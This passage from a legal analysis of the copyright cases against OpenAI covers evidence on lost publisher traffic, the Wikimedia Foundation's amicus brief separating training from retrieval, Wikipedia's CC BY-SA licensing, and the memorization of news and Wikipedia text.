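| Facebook showed fewer links, or the reader lost interest | 900,000 | $27,000 |
| ChatGPT answered using other websites | 400,000 | $12,000 |
| ChatGPT used the site's review but gave only facts from it | 150,000 | $4,500 |
| ChatGPT repeated much of the review's own wording | 50,000 | $1,500 |

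The site's accountant can prove the $90,000, but it is difficult to prove that OpenAI's copying caused readers not to visit. Only the last two rows, which total $6,000, involve ChatGPT using the site's own review, and OpenAI says the $4,500 doesn't count because nobody owns the facts.

Even some of the last $6,000 is uncertain. If OpenAI hadn't copied this review, ChatGPT might have answered from a competitor's, and the reader still wouldn't have visited the publisher's site. Stein could partly avoid that problem by asking what would happen if no AI company copied any publisher's pages without permission. ChatGPT would then have fewer reviews to draw on, and publishers might regain some of the 400,000 visits in the third row too.

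Lost visits take longer to affect a newspaper that depends on subscriptions. If one visit in 2,000 eventually leads to a subscription, losing a million visits means 500 fewer subscribers, but many of them would not have joined until later. The Times could therefore have record subscriptions today and still be losing future subscribers.

### OpenAI's evidence and the amici's figures

OpenAI relies mainly on Goldfarb's finding that people did not visit the publishers' sites less after they started using ChatGPT. Studying individuals is a good way to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of Google's summaries if the study also follows people who don't use ChatGPT, since both groups see those summaries. This approach is more useful than any industry-wide total for deciding how ChatGPT affected these plaintiffs.

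A finding of no effect can also mean that a study was too small to detect one. Early users of ChatGPT may have been unusually keen readers of news. And if much of the data predates 2025, many of the people Goldfarb studied couldn't yet use ChatGPT to search the web, so the study would be better evidence about the effects of training than of retrieval.

OpenAI's financial evidence is less persuasive. OpenAI points out that Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5 percent in 2025 and that the company's annual report did not name generative AI as a material risk. But Ziff Davis bought CNET in the second half of 2024, so 2025 was its first full year with CNET's revenue. In August 2026, it wrote down the value of its health media unit by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. The write-down doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall, but it makes the 2025 growth weaker evidence for OpenAI. The day before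 the write-down, The Times reported a 20.7 percent rise in quarterly digital advertising revenue.

The publishers had a chance to test Goldfarb's work, because federal rules require an expert hired for a case to disclose the data and reasoning behind an opinion, and they allow a judge to exclude the opinion if its method is unreliable.

If a survey like Digital Content Next's appeared only in an amicus brief, OpenAI's lawyers would have no chance to find out why some members had answered and others hadn't, or whether a few large sites had skewed the result. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts never studied ChatGPT's effect, and a survey like this can't replace such a study.

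The publishers may not need a study to avoid losing on this point. OpenAI has the burden of proof, so if Stein accepts that lost visits count, a serious flaw in Goldfarb's method could be enough for him to deny OpenAI summary judgment on factor four.

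## Wikimedia's case for separating training from retrieval

Wikipedia has also lost readers since ChatGPT appeared, but the Wikimedia Foundation isn't asking for the ruling the newspapers want. Its brief of October 29 (ECF 2361), filed in support of neither party, reaches three conclusions, according to Rijo:

1. Training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use.
2. Fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.
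3. Copying a page from a website should not count as a use by itself.

The foundation defends training mainly by pointing to its benefits. In a statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit*, it warned that too strict a version of fair use would limit the tools available to open source projects like Wikipedia. C-Level's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) reports that language models can help volunteers find vandalism, copyright violations and articles that need work. These are real benefits, but a program that detects vandalism could learn a lot from Wikipedia's own editing history without copying any newspapers.

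On retrieval, the foundation told Stein that chatbots disturb "the flow of information between human authors and audiences." It predicts that blanket fair use would lead publishers to close off more of the web. That would hurt Wikipedia, because its editors have to base articles on published sources. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), a July blog post, similarly used Wikipedia to argue that courts should also count what society loses when sources of information weaken. But the post quotes a complaint that AI companies exploit Wikipedia "to train its own competitors," while the foundation accepts the training.

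The best argument for the conclusion about copying pages is that a judge can infer very little from a copy until somebody does something with it. Browsers copy a page to display it, and archives and researchers copy millions of pages to preserve or study them. If each copy were a separate use, web users, archives and researchers would need a separate defense for every copy.

### How Wikipedia's license works

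Wikipedia's volunteers own the copyright in what they write. When they save an edit, they agree to release it under a standard license called Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0, or CC BY-SA 4.0. Anyone may then copy the text, even to sell it, on two main conditions:

- **Credit.** A person who shares the text must identify its source and license and say whether they changed it. A link to a page with the necessary information can be enough.
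- **Sharing under the same terms.** A person who adapts the text and shares the result must let others reuse the adaptation under the same license or a compatible one.

Both conditions apply only when someone shares the text with the public. A company can download all of Wikipedia and copy it internally without crediting anyone or relying on fair use. The same is probably true of training, unless the company later distributes a model that contains recognizable copies.

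Wikimedia's acceptance of training and scraping is therefore a smaller concession than it looks. Wikipedia's license already allows most of the copying involved, so Wikimedia gives up very little. The New York Times has never given the public that permission and would lose much more under the same rule, though this doesn't make Wikimedia wrong about the law.

The license also explains why the foundation cares so much about retrieval. Under its terms, the license doesn't apply where an exception to copyright already allows the use. If Stein held that retrieval was fair use even when an answer reproduced a page, OpenAI could reproduce Wikipedia articles without crediting them or sharing its adaptations under the same license.

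Courts enforce such conditions when fair use doesn't apply. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied free model-railroad software without giving the credit that the software's license required. The Federal Circuit, a specialized appeals court whose copyright rulings don't bind Stein, held that violating such a condition could be copyright infringement.

The draft book *Commons Captured* (2026) goes too far in saying that the license has "no enforcement mechanism for what AI systems do." An editor could sue, but usually only after registering the copyright, and few would do that over a paragraph.

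### One answer with and without credit

Suppose Wikipedia has an article on the (invented) Harrow Point lighthouse, with a 150-word section about its keeper. The section begins, "The lamp went dark only once in Ada Finch's 41 years at Harrow Point, on the night she rowed out to rescue the crew of the *Merrow*." A user asks ChatGPT about the keeper, and ChatGPT fetches the article.

| ChatGPT's answer | If reproducing the page requires a license | If retrieval is always fair use |
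|---|---|---|
| The whole section, with no credit | Breaks the credit condition | Lawful |
| The whole section, with a link to the article and its license | Meets the conditions | Lawful, and the credit is optional |
| A close rewrite of the section, with the same links | Also has to carry the same license | Lawful under any terms |
| "Ada Finch was the keeper for 41 years." | Needs no license | Lawful |

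OpenAI could easily meet the credit condition, since it says Browse already links to its sources. Leaving out the link would harm Wikipedia more than including it would burden OpenAI, because a reader who doesn't know where the text came from can't check its sources or correct a mistake. In October 2025 the foundation also warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

The duty to share under the same terms is harder to apply. In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group* (2015), a mapmaker had used a photograph released under an earlier version of this license on the cover of an atlas. A federal judge in Washington held that the mapmaker didn't have to release the whole atlas on the same terms, because it was a collection, not an adaptation of the photograph. By that reasoning, ChatGPT could place the lighthouse section next to its own paragraphs without having to license those paragraphs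 the same way. If ChatGPT blended the section with three other articles, it would be much harder to tell which sentences had to carry the license.

Another question is what harm the missing credit does under factor four. Wikipedia charges nothing for the text, so its editors lose no sale or license fee. The statute mentions the "value" of a work as well as its market, and the court in *Jacobsen* recognized that people who give their work away can still benefit economically from the credit. But Wikimedia needs a broader reading of factor four than the newspapers do, because they can point to financial losses.

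If chatbots had to respect each site's license, they would need to include a link when using 150 words from Wikipedia. Using the same amount from a newspaper such as The Times would probably require a contract, not just credit.

### Agreement with each side

| Act | Wikimedia | OpenAI | News publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a page | Not a use by itself | Part of training or Browse | Infringement at the acquisition stage |
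| Training | Probably fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |
| Reproducing fetched pages in answers | Probably not fair use | Browse is fair use, but particular answers need separate analysis | Not fair use |

The Justice Department also separates training from outputs. Wikimedia and OpenAI may disagree less about retrieval than it seems. OpenAI says that Browse "is not designed to share protected expression." If so, an answer that reproduces the lighthouse section is a malfunction, and OpenAI could accept liability for it while keeping Browse. They disagree more if Wikimedia also objects, as the publishers do, to the excerpt that Browse gives the model.

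Press accounts of the brief differ on how far the duty to respect licenses extends. C-Level describes a duty that applies to content that chatbots reproduce. *ウィキメディア財団、AI学習とRAGでフェアユースの線引きを提案 NYタイムズ対OpenAI訴訟で意見書提出* (久遠, 2026) describes one that covers use for "grounding," which could include an excerpt that no user sees. C-Level's narrower version fits better with Wikimedia's view of copying. If copying a page isn't a use by itself, it is hard to see why copying part of it into a prompt would be one.

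The argument about copying conflicts with the publishers' and authors' requests that Stein hold OpenAI liable for acquisition alone. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025) reported that OpenAI tried in July 2025 to have claims over downloaded training data dismissed, but Stein let the authors' download claims continue. Wikimedia's argument could give OpenAI much of what it failed to get then.

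The argument could be limited to pages that their owners put on the open web, in which case it wouldn't help OpenAI with pirated books. A broader version, in which no copy counts until somebody uses it, would also defeat the authors' claim.

Taken literally, the argument also fits poorly with the statute. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and section 107 refers to "use by reproduction in copies," which treats reproduction as a kind of use. If a scraped copy weren't a use, OpenAI would have no fair use defense for it but might still have infringed the right to reproduce. Stein would also have to explain *Texaco*, where the scientist had mostly just filed his copies away.

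Sag puts the point better when he calls acquisition "not a distinct use." On that view, the copy is still a reproduction that needs a defense, but the judge evaluates it by the purpose it served.

Copyright would then give website owners little protection against scraping for a lawful purpose, even when the scraping costs them money. Copyhype cites the Wikimedia Foundation's estimate that bots associated with AI training account for nearly a third of its automated requests or traffic. Wikimedia can limit how often software requests its pages, which deals with that cost more directly than a copyright suit would.

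### Short summaries and memorized text

A short factual summary, like the sentence about Finch's 41 years, doesn't need a license, for the same reason that Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's abridgment claims. MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Dismiss Copyright Suit By Newspapers Against OpenAI, Microsoft* reported that he dismissed them with prejudice, so the Center can't bring them again in his court.

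Wikimedia has a strong reason to want that principle upheld. Wikipedia's editors take facts from published sources and restate them with citations, much as OpenAI says Browse does. A rule that required chatbot companies to get permission for every summary of a news article would make it unclear whether much of Wikipedia is legal.

Fiction is riskier to summarize because the novelist invented the events. On October 27, 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs, including summaries of their novels, infringed their copyrights, though he left fair use for later. Sag's *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)* called the ruling "a fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction and warned that it endangered thousands of Wikipedia entries. Wikipedia would have a better fair use defense than a company selling chatbot subscriptions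 because it is a nonprofit reference work. But it would still benefit if Stein found only close retellings infringing, not summaries in general.

Memorized text is the hardest case for a rule that separates training from retrieval. ChatGPT might reproduce the lighthouse section because it has just fetched the article or because the model memorized it during training, and the user sees the same 150 words either way. Rijo describes Wikimedia as objecting to fetching pages and reproducing them, an objection that wouldn't cover memorized text. C-Level describes the foundation as wanting permission to be required for protected material that chatbots reproduce in answers, which would cover memorized text too.

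C-Level's version makes more sense because the license depends on whether someone shares the text, not on how they stored it. A developer shouldn't be able to avoid giving credit by having the model memorize an article instead of looking it up. Under that version, training could still be fair use even if a particular answer infringed copyright.

Memorization of news articles seems rare. OpenAI's expert entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. With prompts designed to force regurgitation, he recovered an average of 2.3 percent of the text of 19 articles. Models may memorize Wikipedia more than these figures suggest, because many other websites copy its articles, and repeated passages are easier to memorize. GPT-3 was also trained on its Wikipedia data about 3.4 times over, more than on any other portion of its training data,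 according to OpenAI's paper on the model.

### Wikimedia's interests and its claim about the parties

The A.V. Club joked, fairly, that Wikipedia had joined the case "on the side of… Wikipedia." In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced partnerships with Microsoft, a defendant in the case, and with Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI and Perplexity. *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* describes the arrangement as financial support in exchange for making Wikipedia's data easier to train on. The companies could copy the text for free, so they are paying for convenient access.

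*Commons Captured* reports that in April 2024 foundation executives acknowledged that most of their enterprise customers were "not compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules." That undercuts the foundation a little, since it was taking money from companies that weren't giving its volunteers the credit they were owed. It also explains why the foundation wants a court to confirm that the license's conditions apply to retrieval, since asking politely evidently hadn't been enough, even with paying customers.

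The volunteers who own the text may be warier of AI than the foundation's lawyers are. Wikipedia banned AI-generated content earlier in 2026, according to The A.V. Club, although editors still use AI tools to detect plagiarism and vandalism.

The foundation's claim that neither side had explored the effects of retrieval in depth is wrong about retrieval in general. OpenAI's brief in the news cases has about nine pages on Browse and about five on training, though OpenAI relies on its other brief for some of the training argument. The publishers' opposition had also attacked retrieval six days before Wikimedia filed.

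The claim is more accurate for openly licensed work. OpenAI discusses licenses for Browse in terms of permission implied when a publisher doesn't block its software, not conditions an author has written down. The publishers are seeking damages and have little reason to discuss authors who would settle for a link. A ruling written with only paid news in mind could still determine whether those authors are entitled to a link.
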